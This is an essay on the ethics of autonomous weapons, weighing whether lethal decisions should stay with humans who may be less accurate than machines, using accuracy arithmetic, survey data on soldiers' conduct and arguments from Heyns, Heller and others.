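# Less accurate human decisions in war, and the moral burden of killing rightly

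## The question and the distinctions it needs

An autonomous weapon is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Armed forces want such weapons because they are fast, keep soldiers out of danger and, in some tasks, are precise. Many critics worry that machines will kill the wrong people. Christof Heyns, a South African lawyer who had investigated unlawful killings for the United Nations, made a different objection in *Autonomous weapons systems* (2016). He wrote that a machine "cannot do justice to the gravity of the decision whether to use force", "even if it may be more accurate than humans". Heller, in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, disagrees and quotes the sentence as an example of the belief that killing requires a moral judgement only humans possess.

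The "even if" matters most. Someone who objects only because machines might confuse farmers with fighters would have no objection left once the machines stopped confusing them, but Heyns would still object. If the machine really is more accurate, keeping the decision with a person means accepting extra errors, and some of those errors may kill civilians.

Heyns (2017), in *Autonomous weapons in armed conflict and the right to a dignified life*, divided the debate into "can they do it?" and "should they do it?". People who ask only the first question will accept any weapon that targets at least as well as humans do, provided someone can answer for its errors. Heyns thought that a machine which clearly surpassed human targeting, and could save many lives, would "haunt the debate". He argued that even then nobody should permit full autonomy, because of the rights to life and dignity of the person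 under attack. Shany (2025), in *Programmed to Obey*, raises a similar worry that weapons which obeyed every rule of the law of war might still clash with the humanitarian spirit behind those rules. Neither argument depends on a high opinion of soldiers. *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* (2025), a reply to Heller, denies that its case against the weapons rests on humans in war being good, or even mostly good.

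The first question is whether it can ever be right to leave a lethal decision (a decision whether to use deadly force against a particular person or group) with a human who will get it wrong more often than an available machine. The second is about people who rightly kill someone and then have to live with having done it.

The burden on those people matters here because it enters the comparison between human and machine, and people disagree about whether it counts for or against leaving the decision to humans. On one view it counts against. A soldier who kills rightly may carry the burden for decades, and a machine would have spared him, so an army that insists on human deciders harms its soldiers as well as making more errors. The philosopher Bradley Strawser holds, as Heller reports, that it is wrong to order people to run unnecessary lethal risks for a good cause. Strawser had bodily danger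 in mind, but his reasoning extends easily enough to other kinds of lasting harm.

On the opposite view, the burden is part of the reason to have a human decide. Rosert and Sauer (2019), in *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons*, argue that humans should in principle always make the life-and-death decisions on the battlefield. Heller quotes their complaint that a military which hands killing to machines outsources its "moral costs", so that no combatant's mind bears the weight of the responsibility. They regard relief from this burden, which the first view welcomes, as a loss. Anyone judging how many errors are worth accepting to have a human decide therefore also has to judge what the burden is worth.

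### Where the human stands

The definition of an autonomous weapon given above follows the US Department of Defense's 2012 definition, which Horowitz (2016) also uses in *The Ethics & Morality of Robotic Warfare*. But Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, complains that no one can agree on what the term means. Governments have so far produced only a provisional wording. The *Rolling text* (2025), a working draft from the GGE on LAWS, a UN group of government experts, defines a lethal autonomous weapon system as one that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator intervening in those tasks. The draft still counts a system as autonomous if a human set the target's parameters beforehand.

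A human can hold three positions towards such a machine.

- **Deciding.** A person chooses each target, or each specific group of targets, and the weapon carries out the choice. Horowitz's example is a medium-range air-to-air missile: the pilot launches it on long-range radar data, generally without seeing the other aircraft, and the missile then finds its own way. A human approver, who must accept or reject a target that a machine proposes, also belongs here.
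- **Supervising with power to stop.** The machine selects and attacks while a person watches with an override switch.
- **Absent.** The machine selects and attacks, and nobody is watching, or nobody could intervene in time.

One gun can move between these positions in a moment. Many navies protect ships with rapid-fire systems in which, as Horowitz describes them, an operator normally identifies incoming missiles or planes and fires at them. When too many arrive at once, the operator switches to an automatic mode and the computer does the targeting and firing, though the operator can still override it. The operator has gone from deciding to supervising, so if he freezes, the attack goes ahead, whereas an attack that needed his approval would not.

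The US definition of autonomous weapons includes both supervised and unsupervised ones, so a weapon called autonomous may or may not have a human overseeing it. Horowitz's example of one without a human is the Israeli Harpy, a missile that loiters until it detects a certain type of radar and then destroys it, whether the radar is on a military base or on top of a school. Homeland Security News Wire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* gives two more recent reports, both of attacks on people in Ukraine in 2026. In June, a Ukrainian developer claimed that ten drones, cut off from their communications link, had found and attacked targets by themselves, reportedly killing Russian soldiers. In July, a Russian drone killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia. Ukrainian air defence commanders concluded that it had guided itself, since it carried a processor and cameras but apparently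 no antenna for an operator. Both reports need some caution, because the first rests on the developer's word and the second on an inference from wreckage.

"Absent" also needs a qualification, because a person always activates the weapon. Heller argues that an autonomous weapon decides nothing; it executes targeting rules set by people who have decided to kill. In a 2018 passage that Heller quotes, the Red Cross contrasted ordinary commanders with users of autonomous weapons. An ordinary commander orders an immediate attack on a specific armoured vehicle at a specific street corner. The user of an autonomous weapon releases it against any vehicle with a certain technical signature, within an area of so many square kilometres, at some point in the next few hours. Heller replies that armies have long fought this way, citing the Mark 46 torpedo, which has been in service since the early 1960s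 and attacks whatever submarine it finds in range.

Heller seems right that a human decision lies behind every such killing. But that mostly affects how to word Heyns's claim, not its substance. Heyns wanted a human to make a new decision each time about whether to use force. Someone who approved a category of targets in the morning has not made that decision about the particular person killed in the afternoon.

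States have not settled which position the law should require. In November 2026 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons gave the UN experts who meet under that treaty two more years to develop an instrument, but left open whether it would be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). The ICRC (2026), the Red Cross committee that promotes the law of war, regretted that the parties had not agreed to negotiate a binding one. The experts' draft of December 2025 calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", but the main purpose it gives for that control is compliance with international law. This does not resolve Heyns's case, where the machine complies better than the person.

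### Who may be killed

The legal meaning of "the wrong people" comes mostly from two rules of the law of war. Under one of them, distinction, attackers may aim only at military targets. Suppose a patrol sees a man with a rifle at the edge of a wood. The soldiers may shoot him if he is an enemy fighter but not if he is a hunter. If they cannot tell, they must presume he is a civilian. They also may not attack a fighter who is surrendering, or one who is wounded and out of action.

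Distinction also permits more killing than people tend to expect. Heyns notes that commanders may target categories of people by status or conduct, without showing that the individual poses an immediate lethal threat. An enemy soldier asleep in his barracks is generally a lawful target. Many lawful killings are therefore nothing like self-defence, which matters when we ask what the killer has to live with.

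Proportionality is the rule that attackers must not cause civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the military advantage they expect. A commander might lawfully destroy a large ammunition depot knowing that the blast would probably kill a civilian watchman. Flattening a full apartment block to kill one sniper would almost certainly break the rule. For cases between these two, the rule gives no formula for weighing civilian harm against military advantage, so lawyers rely on common sense, good faith and what a reasonable military commander would do. The answer for the same target also changes as the fighting does. Destroying a bridge, for example, brings a large advantage on the day the enemy needs to cross it and perhaps very little a week later.

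Both sides of that balance are forecasts. Before the attack, the commander weighs expected harm against anticipated advantage with whatever information he has, and he can weigh them well and still be wrong about what happens.

### Four killings at a checkpoint

Because of that gap, whether a killing was justified is a separate question from whether it turned out right. Suppose soldiers at a checkpoint have a credible warning about a bomb in a white van. A white van drives at the barrier and doesn't stop for signals or warning shots, so a soldier fires and kills the driver. The van may have been carrying explosives, or the driver may have been a plumber whose brakes had failed.

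In another version of the case, there is no warning. A white van approaches slowly and stops where it should, and a soldier who lost a friend the day before shoots the driver out of rage. This van, too, may hold either explosives or tools.

| | The van held a bomb | The van held tools |
|---|---|---|
| **The evidence justified firing** | Justified and borne out by the facts | Justified on the evidence but mistaken |
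| **The evidence did not justify firing** | Unjustified but lucky | Unjustified and mistaken |

From here on, *correct lethal decision* refers to the top left cell, a decision to kill that was justified on the available evidence and that the facts bore out, in that the person was a lawful target and the force was proportionate. Both plumbers are victims of a *mistaken killing*, the killing of someone wrongly taken for a lawful target, though few people would pass the same judgment on the two soldiers who shot them. Anyone who checked only whether the dead man had a bomb would count the lucky soldier's decision as correct, even though the available evidence did not justify it.

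Some killings are hard to classify. A commander may strike a lawful target, expecting no civilian deaths, and kill six people sheltering in a cellar nobody knew about. He mistook no one for a fighter, but his judgement of proportion did not match the facts, so the decision was not correct in this sense, even if he had good grounds for it. The law of war also applies to both sides alike, so a soldier fighting for an aggressor can make a correct lethal decision. Whether he has also killed rightly in a moral sense is a separate dispute.

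The burden at issue is mainly that of the soldier in the top left cell, who shot the bomber. The soldier who shot the plumber after a fair warning killed an innocent man, and nobody finds it strange if he grieves. But the soldier who shot the bomber did what he ought to have done and would be right to do it again, so no error explains any burden he carries. Better training and better sensors would not help him, because a soldier who was never wrong about the facts would avoid all mistaken killings but still have to carry justified ones like this.

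### What "burden" means, and whose it is

Writers on the subject use the word "burden" for at least three things. Someone may be *responsible* for a killing, meaning that he made the decision and must answer for it. This is true whatever he feels, and it doesn't imply that he was at fault. He may *judge himself guilty*, a belief that can be false. Or he may suffer *distress*, such as nightmares or numbness, which clinicians can try to measure.

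Responsibility for a death, the judgement that one did wrong, and distress can each occur without the others. Heller repeats a drone pilot's remark that remote combat is "like a video game", but a man who enjoys the work is no less responsible for the people he kills. A radio operator who passed on an order in good faith may condemn himself for a death he was not responsible for. Another soldier may conclude that he did wrong and still sleep well. The soldier at the barrier may wake every night for a year while believing, correctly, that he had to fire. Moral injury, which is lasting psychological harm from acts that one's own moral beliefs condemn, combines a judgement of wrong with distress, so it covers only some of these cases.

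Keeping the three apart helps clarify the dispute over Rosert and Sauer. Heller replies to them that hardly anyone in a firefight contemplates the meaning of taking life, that many who kill from a distance feel little afterwards, and that whoever programs or activates an autonomous weapon may well feel burdened by what it does. These points are nearly all about distress. They count against the view that the killer has to suffer, but much less against the view that a particular person should have made the decision and should have to answer for it. Rosert and Sauer's phrase mentions both the psyche and responsibility, so it can be read either way.

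Three people may carry the burden. The person who fires is often the only one who sees the target, even if only on a screen. The commander who authorises the attack has usually done the weighing that proportionality requires. The political leader who orders the war chooses no particular target and will never learn the names of most of the people who die, including some of the leader's own soldiers. Horowitz reports a fear that autonomous weapons would let leaders and soldiers stop feeling responsible, because they would not understand how the machine reached its choice and would not have to account for it. He thinks militaries could in theory prevent this by making sure that operators understand the weapon and feel personally accountable for its use.

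If a machine replaces the soldier at the checkpoint and fires on the white van, which holds a bomb, no person has pulled the trigger. The commander who placed the machine there, with a rule about vans that do not stop, authorised the driver's death hours before the driver set out. The position of the leader who sent the army is the same as before.

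## What accuracy means in a lethal decision, and how humans and machines compare

Heyns granted that a machine might be more accurate than a soldier. Accuracy, in the plain sense, is the share of all decisions, both to attack and to hold fire, that are right. A weapon can be more accurate than a soldier by this measure and still kill more civilians.

Suppose 1,000 people come within range of a soldier's position over some weeks, of whom 100 are lawful targets and 900 are civilians. The soldier attacks 80 of the targets and 45 of the civilians, killing them all. He was right about those 80 targets and the 855 civilians he left alone, so 935 of his 1,000 decisions were correct. Two machines, A and B, must make the same decisions about the same 1,000 people.

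| | Lawful targets attacked | Missed targets | Mistaken killings | Accuracy | Civilians as a share of those attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Soldier** | 80 | 20 | 45 | 93.5% | 36% |
| **Machine A** | 90 | 10 | 18 | 97.2% | 17% |
| **Machine B** | 100 | 0 | 54 | 94.6% | 35% |

Machine A is better than the soldier in every column. Machine B is more accurate than the soldier but kills nine more civilians. It scores higher because it misses no targets, and accuracy counts all errors equally, so 20 fewer missed targets outweigh nine extra mistaken killings. But there is no reason to treat killing a civilian as equal to leaving alive an enemy fighter who may still be dangerous. A weapon that never fired would be 90% accurate here, since it would be right about all 900 civilians.

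If we know only that a machine is "more accurate" than a soldier, we can't tell whether it is like A or like B. The claim has no moral weight until we know how the machine's errors divide between mistaken killings and missed targets. The last column doesn't settle the matter either, because machine B also does slightly better than the soldier on that measure, by attacking more legitimate targets as well as more people it shouldn't attack. The error rate reported for Lavender, an Israeli system that marks people as suspected militants, is the same kind of figure, since it is a share of the people marked.

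A recognition system typically gives each person a score for how strongly he resembles a lawful target, and treats him as one if the score is above a cut-off that people have chosen. Lowering the cut-off means missing fewer fighters and killing more civilians. A and B in the table could be the same machine at two settings. Going from A's setting to B's would kill ten more fighters and 36 more civilians, and somebody has to decide whether to do that, even with a better sensor. Soldiers also have a cut-off, which is how sure they want to be before they fire, but nobody can observe it directly.

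### Why the number moves

If the same 100 fighters were in a town among 9,900 civilians instead of 900, and error rates stayed the same, the soldier would still attack 80 fighters but would kill 495 civilians. Machine A would kill 198 civilians and machine B 594. The soldier's accuracy would rise to about 94.9%, even though he would mistakenly kill eleven times as many people as before. Machine B's accuracy would fall to 94.1%, so it would now be less accurate than the soldier. Both accuracy figures would change only because there were more civilians. At these error rates, B is more accurate than the soldier only where more than about one person in 21 is a lawful target.

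Error rates depend on the conditions and the user. *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons*, a 2024 article in the journal *Ethics and Armed Forces*, illustrates this with a rifle, taking reliability in its simplest sense of how often the rifle jams. A rifle that rarely jams in a temperate forest will jam more often in a swamp, and more often still in a sandy desert. A sandstorm can make a system unreliable that worked well an hour earlier. Snow glare hinders optical sensors, and thick foliage hides body heat. Reliability also depends on training, because a trained marine knows to clear sand from the breech and a novice doesn't. The article concludes that we should ask whether a system is reliable for a given task in the hands of a given user.

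The article's example of the anti-radiation missile is harder to score for accuracy. Like the Harpy, the missile homes in on emissions and generally cannot tell a military source from a civilian one. If a crew fires it where both are present and it destroys the civilian one, it has worked exactly as designed. The article blames the crew for negligent use. That seems right about blame, but an army that recorded only malfunctions would not count the people killed at the civilian site.

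Enemies can also adapt to a machine. Fighters who learn that it recognises uniforms can take theirs off, and if it holds fire for raised hands, they can raise their hands. Critics of autonomous weapons often cite this sort of deception, which lawyers call perfidy when a fighter feigns surrender, injury or civilian status in order to attack. Heller replies that soldiers are bad at spotting it too. He reasons that perfidy would have died out long ago if humans could generally see through it, because it exposes the person who tries it to attack. This is a fair point about soldiers, but it doesn't show that machines would be equally easy or hard to fool. Because enemies adapt, earlier test results may not hold once the enemy knows about the machine.

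*Reliability Standards* also argues that one cannot compare a machine's reliability directly with a human's. A robot rifleman's performance depends on the people who repair, arm and transport it, so the article proposes comparing humans using autonomous weapons with humans using traditional ones. This helps to state the problem properly, though it doesn't solve it. The rows of the table should stand for two ways of running a force, one in which soldiers choose the targets and one in which a machine does, each with its own crews, training and habits. An army could still find that the second way killed fewer civilians in a particular kind of fighting, but it could not infer that the same would hold in the next war.

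### Decisions with no answer key

The worked example also assumes that every decision has a right answer that someone could in principle check. This is mostly true of distinction, since the man at the edge of the wood is either a fighter or a hunter. With proportionality, someone can later compare the attacker's forecast of civilian harm with the number of people who died, but nobody can check in the same way whether that harm was "excessive".

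Heller borrows an example from another lawyer, Jeroen van den Boogaard, who asks how much civilian infrastructure an army may wreck to destroy one tank with four soldiers in it. Elliot Winter has proposed measuring both sides of the balance in a common unit, with military advantage counted as lives saved and injuries prevented. Heller doubts this always works, since any such conversion already contains value judgements. He accepts that machines will struggle here but denies that this favours soldiers, because many military lawyers doubt that humans can truly apply the proportionality test either.

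If so, there is no standard for grading either a human or a machine. A tester could measure how often a machine agrees with experienced commanders, but that would show only whether it resembled them. The claim that a machine complies better with the law of war than a soldier does can therefore be well supported for distinction and for forecasts of harm, but close to meaningless for the judgement between them.

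Heller thinks precision gives machines an advantage even so. He considers a tiny drone that kills with three grams of explosive to the forehead, and argues that its attack will always be proportionate as long as the target is a military objective, since the expected harm to bystanders is zero. But his argument depends on that condition, which precision can't guarantee. A drone can hit exactly the person it aims at and still kill the wrong man, for example because it has the wrong face in its memory.

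### What the Army's survey measured

Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, argued that robots could eventually obey the laws of war better than soldiers do. They wouldn't have to be perfect, only better than the people they replace. A robot has no life to protect, so it can hold fire where a soldier would shoot to be safe, and it doesn't get angry. Arkin relied on a survey of American troops in Iraq, the Office of the U.S. Army Surgeon General's *Mental Health Advisory Team (MHAT) IV Operation Iraqi Freedom 05-07* (2006), as evidence that the human standard is low.

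A team carried out the study between 28 August and 3 October 2006 at the request of the commanding general in Iraq, according to the Department of Defense's *Mental Health Advisory Team IV Findings* (2008). The study covered 1,320 soldiers and 447 marines, according to the Army's announcement, *Mental Health Advisory Team IV Findings Released* (Harben, 2007). For the first time, the team asked about battlefield ethics.

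*Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment* (Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues, 2011) reprints the soldiers' answers. Of the 1,320 soldiers, 77 (6%) said they had hit or kicked a non-combatant when it wasn't necessary, and 173 (13%) said they had needlessly damaged or destroyed private property. Eleven per cent said that members of their unit "modified" the rules of engagement to get the mission done, and 6% said that members ignored them. The U.S. Army's *Gen. Petraeus Urges Troops to Adhere to Ethical Standards* acknowledged that only 47% of soldiers and 38% of marines agreed that non-combatants should be treated with dignity and respect. Human Rights First highlighted an answer that bears directly on distinction, which was that 17% of each group agreed that *all* non-combatants should be treated as insurgents.

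Sources differ on a widely repeated number, the share of soldiers who would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent non-combatant. Type Investigations' *Iraq Vets Bear Witness* (2007) gives 55% for soldiers and 40% for marines. Warner and colleagues report 581 of 1,320 soldiers, or 44%. The 44% may be a share of everyone in the sample, including soldiers who left the question blank, and the 55% a share of only those who answered. By either figure, about half of the soldiers did not say they would report it.

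The survey is imperfect evidence for Arkin's argument. The answers are self-reports, and some soldiers will have kept quiet about what they did even though the survey was anonymous. But these troops were in the middle of a war, and the Sun Journal reported that 62% of them knew someone who had been seriously injured or killed, or had had a teammate become a casualty, so the figures shouldn't be taken to represent the whole Army. Several soldiers may also have been thinking of the same comrade when they said that people in their unit ignored the rules.

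A bigger difficulty is that these answers don't show how often soldiers shot the wrong person. Kicking a prisoner is wrong, but it isn't a misidentification. Of the four killings at the checkpoint, the survey is evidence about the one in which a soldier fires out of rage. It has little bearing on the one in which a soldier fires after a credible warning and kills a plumber whose brakes have failed. A machine without anger might prevent the rage killing and still make the honest mistake, perhaps more often than a human would. Arkin's evidence gives us good reason to worry about soldiers' restraint, but we can't derive a figure like 45 in 900 from it.

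Soldiers' conduct can also improve. In the winter of 2007 to 2008, commanders in one American division had every unit go through 60 to 90 minutes of ethics training, in which leaders discussed clips from films such as *Platoon* and *Black Hawk Down* with the soldiers they led in combat. Warner and colleagues compared answers from 397 soldiers in one brigade before the training with answers from 421 afterwards. The share who reported damaging property needlessly fell from 13.6% to 5.0%, and the share who said they would report a comrade for mistreating a non-combatant rose from 36.0% to 58.9%. The study had no comparison group, so other changes during those months could explain part of the improvement. But if even half of it was due to the training, a short session had a substantial effect, and machines should be compared with soldiers who have had that training.

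The researchers also found that the frequency and intensity of combat predicted misconduct better than anything else they measured. Post-traumatic stress disorder did not predict misconduct after they controlled for combat. So soldiers treat civilians worst where they most often have to decide whether to shoot.

### Bias, fatigue and fear

Heller has compiled a long list, drawn from psychology, of human errors of recognition, as opposed to bad conduct. He starts with an example Human Rights Watch used to argue against the machines, in which a frightened mother runs after her two children, shouting at them to stop playing with toy guns near a soldier. The organisation expected a human to recognise fear and a game, and a machine to see two armed individuals and a third one running. Heller thinks machines are good at tasks like telling a toy gun from a real one. He concedes that a human would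 understand the situation better if the toys were perfect replicas and the mother shouted nothing that identified them as toys.

Heller then imagines a different soldier, a new recruit who has not slept for 36 hours, is terrified of dying, and has just seen a close friend killed. In this version, the boys are fifteen. Heller argues that such a soldier is very likely to misread the mother's face or fire by reflex, even if he is capable of good judgement.

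Some of his evidence concerns how certain people need to be before they shoot. Joshua Correll and colleagues briefly showed students and members of the public images of black and white men holding either guns or things like phones and wallets, and asked them to decide quickly whether to shoot. The participants mistakenly shot unarmed black men more often than unarmed white men. They could tell guns from other objects equally well whatever the man's race, but they required less certainty before shooting if he was black. Kevin Fleming and colleagues got a similar result from American military cadets, who made more mistaken decisions to shoot after seeing pictures of Middle Eastern men in traditional dress. Better eyesight would not correct this, because the errors come from requiring less proof before shooting some people than others.

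In other experiments, expectation distorted what people saw or how they interpreted it. Jessica Witt and James Brockmole had students identify objects in other people's hands while holding either a gun or a ball themselves, and those holding guns identified more of the objects as guns. In a simulation with operators of the Patriot air defence system, misleading information about an aircraft impaired decisions more if it arrived early, because the operators had made up their minds by the time the accurate information came.

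Heller links this research to real disasters. In 2021, American forces in Kabul were expecting a suicide attack by a particular kind of car coming from a particular place. They found a car that matched and killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The Air Force general who investigated blamed confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. The drone operators had discounted signs that didn't fit, such as people moving about unexpectedly in the compound. The 2015 attack on the Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Afghanistan, which killed dozens, seems to have involved a cruder mistake. The attackers took the building's arches as confirmation that it was a Taliban base because a nearby base had the same arches, although many other buildings in the region had them too.

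Physical limits also make soldiers less accurate. Heller reports an Army study of 2,000 soldiers in simulated combat, a quarter of whom could not hit 23 of 40 targets, the minimum for qualifying, though the soldiers were not tired. On one task involving memory and decisions, performance fell by 25% for each day without sleep. In a Norwegian study, 59% of severely sleep-deprived cadets were willing to follow an order to shoot at people whom nobody could positively identify as combatants.

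This evidence shows that being human does not by itself make a decider reliable, but it does not give an error rate for soldiers in battle. The laboratory tasks forced people to choose quickly, with no chance to wait, move closer or ask someone. Missing a target is also a different error from shooting the wrong person. In the Kabul strike, people were watching through a machine's camera, so the strike is evidence against that combination of people and equipment rather than against human eyesight alone.

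Heller complains, with good reason, that critics compare real machines with an ideal soldier, but he himself often compares an exhausted recruit with a machine that nobody has built yet. He predicts that it is "only a matter of time" before autonomous weapons obey the law of war better than humans do. He may well be right, but psychological research on soldiers cannot establish it.

### What is known about the machines

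The case for machines is strongest where the law depends on visible behaviour. Heller points out that a soldier legally surrenders by doing one of a few recognised things, such as laying down his arms and raising his hands, whatever he privately intends. Heller cites Nathan Wood, who writes on the ethics of military AI, for the claim that existing autonomous weapons can recognise raised hands. Much the same is true of uniforms, and of many of the acts by which a civilian loses protection, such as firing at soldiers or delivering ammunition to the front line.

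The only figure Heller gives for recognition is from PatScan, a commercial product that can identify some types of weapon, including semi-automatic assault rifles, with nearly 95% certainty. That figure doesn't measure how often the software mistakes a broom for a rifle, which is the number we need for the worked example's town of 9,900 civilians. Even perfect recognition of rifles wouldn't distinguish the hunter at the edge of the wood, who has one, from a fighter.

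The two reported drone attacks in Ukraine in 2026 do not provide a rate either, because nobody can calculate from them how many people the drones observed and correctly left alone.

Autonomous weapons' past successes are a poor guide to their future accuracy because the work they do is changing. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that autonomy itself is not new, and that the urgent issue is the spread of modern AI into a much wider range of operations than earlier, more bounded systems handled. A naval gun that shoots down incoming missiles has few kinds of object to recognise, and over open sea few of them are civilian. Its record is therefore little evidence of what a machine would do in a market street. The organisation, which wants Congress to require a minimum of human involvement, notes that the US Secretary of War has called for adopting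 AI at "wartime speed".

A fair test would show soldiers and machines the same scenes, give them the same time to decide, include people trying to deceive them, and report mistaken killings and missed targets separately for each kind of place. It would also have to let the soldiers wait and look again when they are unsure, as they often do in the field. Heller expects machines to be better at waiting, since they have no instinct for self-preservation. That is plausible if the machines are programmed to wait, but an army that valued its robots highly or was in a hurry might not program them that way.

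### A wrong decision with every advantage

In August 2009, Ray Ramos was leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in the mountains of Khowst, Afghanistan, twenty hours into a twenty-seven-hour firefight. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was tracking his patrol and closing in. His snipers, looking through high-power scopes, reported enemy movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. All the evidence agreed, so he authorised them to fire. They fired on the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded, one of whom nearly lost his sight (Ramos, 2026, *We Shot the Wrong People*).

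Ramos concludes that humans should keep the lethal decision in ground combat. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where there is little clutter. But on a street in a ruined city, a child crouching by the road could be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb, and a soldier has to weigh context and social cues to tell which. Ramos writes that "AI computes; it does not judge," and he regards this as a structural limit that more data will not remove.

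Ramos's distinction between the sky and the street fits what *Reliability Standards* argues about context, and Heller grants that in some cases a human would understand what a machine could not. The two disagree about how common those cases are. Heller believes that a target's intentions are irrelevant in most combat, and he may be right about a war between armies in uniform. Ramos is thinking of wars against enemies who hide among civilians, where the child at the roadside is closer to the ordinary case.

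But the story of the ridge does not help him much. If judgement is the ability to sense that something is wrong when the data look fine, this was an occasion for it, and an experienced leader with an elite unit, air support and working radios did not sense it. Ramos had good grounds for what he did, but the case weakens the view that judgement rescues soldiers when information fails. Ramos's three sources may also have been worth less than three independent ones. A sniper who knows from the radio that the enemy is close is readier to see enemies, and so is the machine-gunner who then hears from the sniper. These influences, along with twenty hours of fighting and climbing, could put the case in Heller's catalogue.

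A machine that received only the same intercepts and reports would presumably have reached the same conclusion as everyone else. Ramos thinks a system that combined the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome. That could only have happened if the feeds contained a contradiction, for instance in data on where the other platoons were, and in that case a machine with the authority to decide might also have held fire. So the example supports giving the leader a machine's help, as Ramos wants, but it gives no accuracy-based reason to leave the final decision to him.

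A better argument for his position comes from the arithmetic. Suppose machine A only proposes targets, and a human approver can reject its proposals but cannot add any. It proposes 108 people, 18 of them civilians. If the approver correctly rejects nine of the civilians and wrongly rejects nine of the fighters, mistaken killings fall from 18 to nine and missed targets rise from ten to 19. The total is still 28 errors, so accuracy stays at 97.2%, but half as many civilians die. If the approver instead rejected 20 fighters along with those nine civilians, accuracy would drop to 96.1%, but nine fewer civilians would die than if the more accurate machine had acted alone.

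This depends on him catching some of the machine's mistakes, which he won't do if he approves everything or makes the same mistakes himself. Ramos's snipers and machine-gunners were there to check each other, and they agreed. A stricter cut-off on the machine might also save those civilians with no human involved, and miss fewer fighters than his review would. Only a trial could show which was better.

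When the panicked call came over the radio, Ramos told his commander at once that it had been his decision and his responsibility. He could say so because he had made the decision, and that would be true whether or not he was more accurate than a machine.

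## Whether a person is owed a human judgement before being killed

Ramos could answer for his decision on the ridge. Some philosophers and lawyers go further and claim that the person being targeted has a right to have a human decide. Suppose machine A kills its 90 fighters and this time harms no civilians. In their view, something has still gone wrong, because no person judged that those 90 should die. Philosophers call this kind of objection deontological, which here means that it would count against the machines even if using them led to the best results.

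Heller complains that such objections would forbid autonomous weapons even where the weapons saved civilians. They would, but this doesn't refute the objections, and he concedes that one either accepts their premises or doesn't. His more useful replies challenge those premises.

Two questions apply to each argument. The first is whether it covers civilians killed by mistake or only fighters killed correctly. If it covers only fighters, an army that keeps a less accurate human decider is putting civilians at greater risk to meet a duty it owes to enemy soldiers. The second is whether a frightened soldier who fires to save his own life would meet the standard applied to machines. If he wouldn't, the argument is an objection to much of the killing that humans do in war, and gives no reason to prefer him to the machine.

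### Deciding afresh

Heyns's argument starts from how grave it is to kill someone. Spelled out, it goes roughly like this:

1. A decision to kill is so grave that whoever makes it must be able to do justice to its gravity.
2. Only a being with a sense of morality, and a life of its own to lose, can do that.
3. The gravity attaches to every use of force, so a human has to "decide afresh" each time.
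4. When an autonomous weapon attacks, nobody decides afresh about that attack.
5. So the attack is wrong, even if the machine picks targets more accurately than a person would.

Heller's reply that the machine decides nothing refutes premise 2. A targeting rule might tell the weapon to fire if the camera image matches one in its database with a probability above 95%, and otherwise to keep searching. The person who approved that rule is the one who decided to kill, and he has a sense of morality and a life to lose.

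The argument then rests on premise 3, and Heller tries to show that hardly anyone believes it. Besides the homing torpedo, he mentions the CAPTOR, a deep-water Cold War mine that fired a torpedo at any Soviet submarine its sonar detected. In barrage fire, gunners fire across an area instead of aiming at a specific target. In reconnaissance by fire, soldiers shoot at a place where the enemy may be hiding, to make him move or shoot back. Nobody singles out the people these methods kill, and armies have long used them without facing the objection that Heyns raises against machines.

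Elke Schwarz and Neil Renic, who wrote *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, answer that critics don't need to believe that a machine decides as a human does. Critics are troubled that the machine takes over a role which people had understood to rest on human judgement. A human now programs or activates a system whose exact targets nobody can know in advance, and Schwarz and Renic doubt that this is the same as deciding to kill in the moment. They think the torpedo and the mine are poor comparisons, because the AI systems that worry critics look for a much broader range of targets and act with far more autonomy. In reconnaissance by fire, a soldier doesn't know who is in the trees, but he still understands what a human being is and what it means to kill one.

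That last point is true, but the commander who switches on an autonomous weapon understands it too. The stronger part of their answer is about time. A soldier shooting into the trees is there to stop if he hears a child or if someone comes out with raised hands, but a commander who approved a category of targets that morning can't. This gives Heyns a reason for premise 3. But gunners who shell a wood from many miles away can't hear the child either, and a mine may explode weeks after it is laid, so anyone who accepts the premise for this reason should also object to some of those practices.

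He should also object to some human approvers. Schwarz and Renic describe targeting systems, of the kind the American Project Maven pioneered, in which a person approves as many as 80 proposed targets an hour, or one every 45 seconds. An approver working at that speed satisfies a rule that a human must be involved, but he is hardly deciding afresh whether each person should die.

Heyns's premises don't depend on who the target is, so they apply to civilians killed by mistake as well as fighters killed correctly. But if a tired soldier mistakes a farmer for a fighter and kills her, it is hard to see what she gained from having a human make the decision, especially if a machine would not have attacked her.

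The frightened soldier is also a problem for the argument. If deciding afresh means weighing what a death amounts to, soldiers in a firefight seldom do it, as Heller pointed out in reply to Rosert and Sauer. If it requires only that the person who fires be able to weigh this, soldiers nearly always meet the standard, but the standard then concerns the killer's capacity rather than what he actually does. Heyns wrote of doing justice to the gravity of the decision, which suggests the more demanding reading.

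### Killing for the right reasons

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, raised two objections to autonomous weapons. The first is that no set of rules can capture moral judgement, so a machine that follows rules will make moral mistakes. This objection would weaken if the machines' answers turned out to be good, but the second would remain even if every answer were right.

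According to one argument, someone who kills in war ought to do so for the right reasons. Acting for a reason requires something like beliefs and desires, and probably consciousness. On this view, machines have none of these, so they cannot kill for the right reasons. The first premise is old. Christian writers on just war, including Augustine and Aquinas, cared about the state of a soldier's will as well as about whom he killed.

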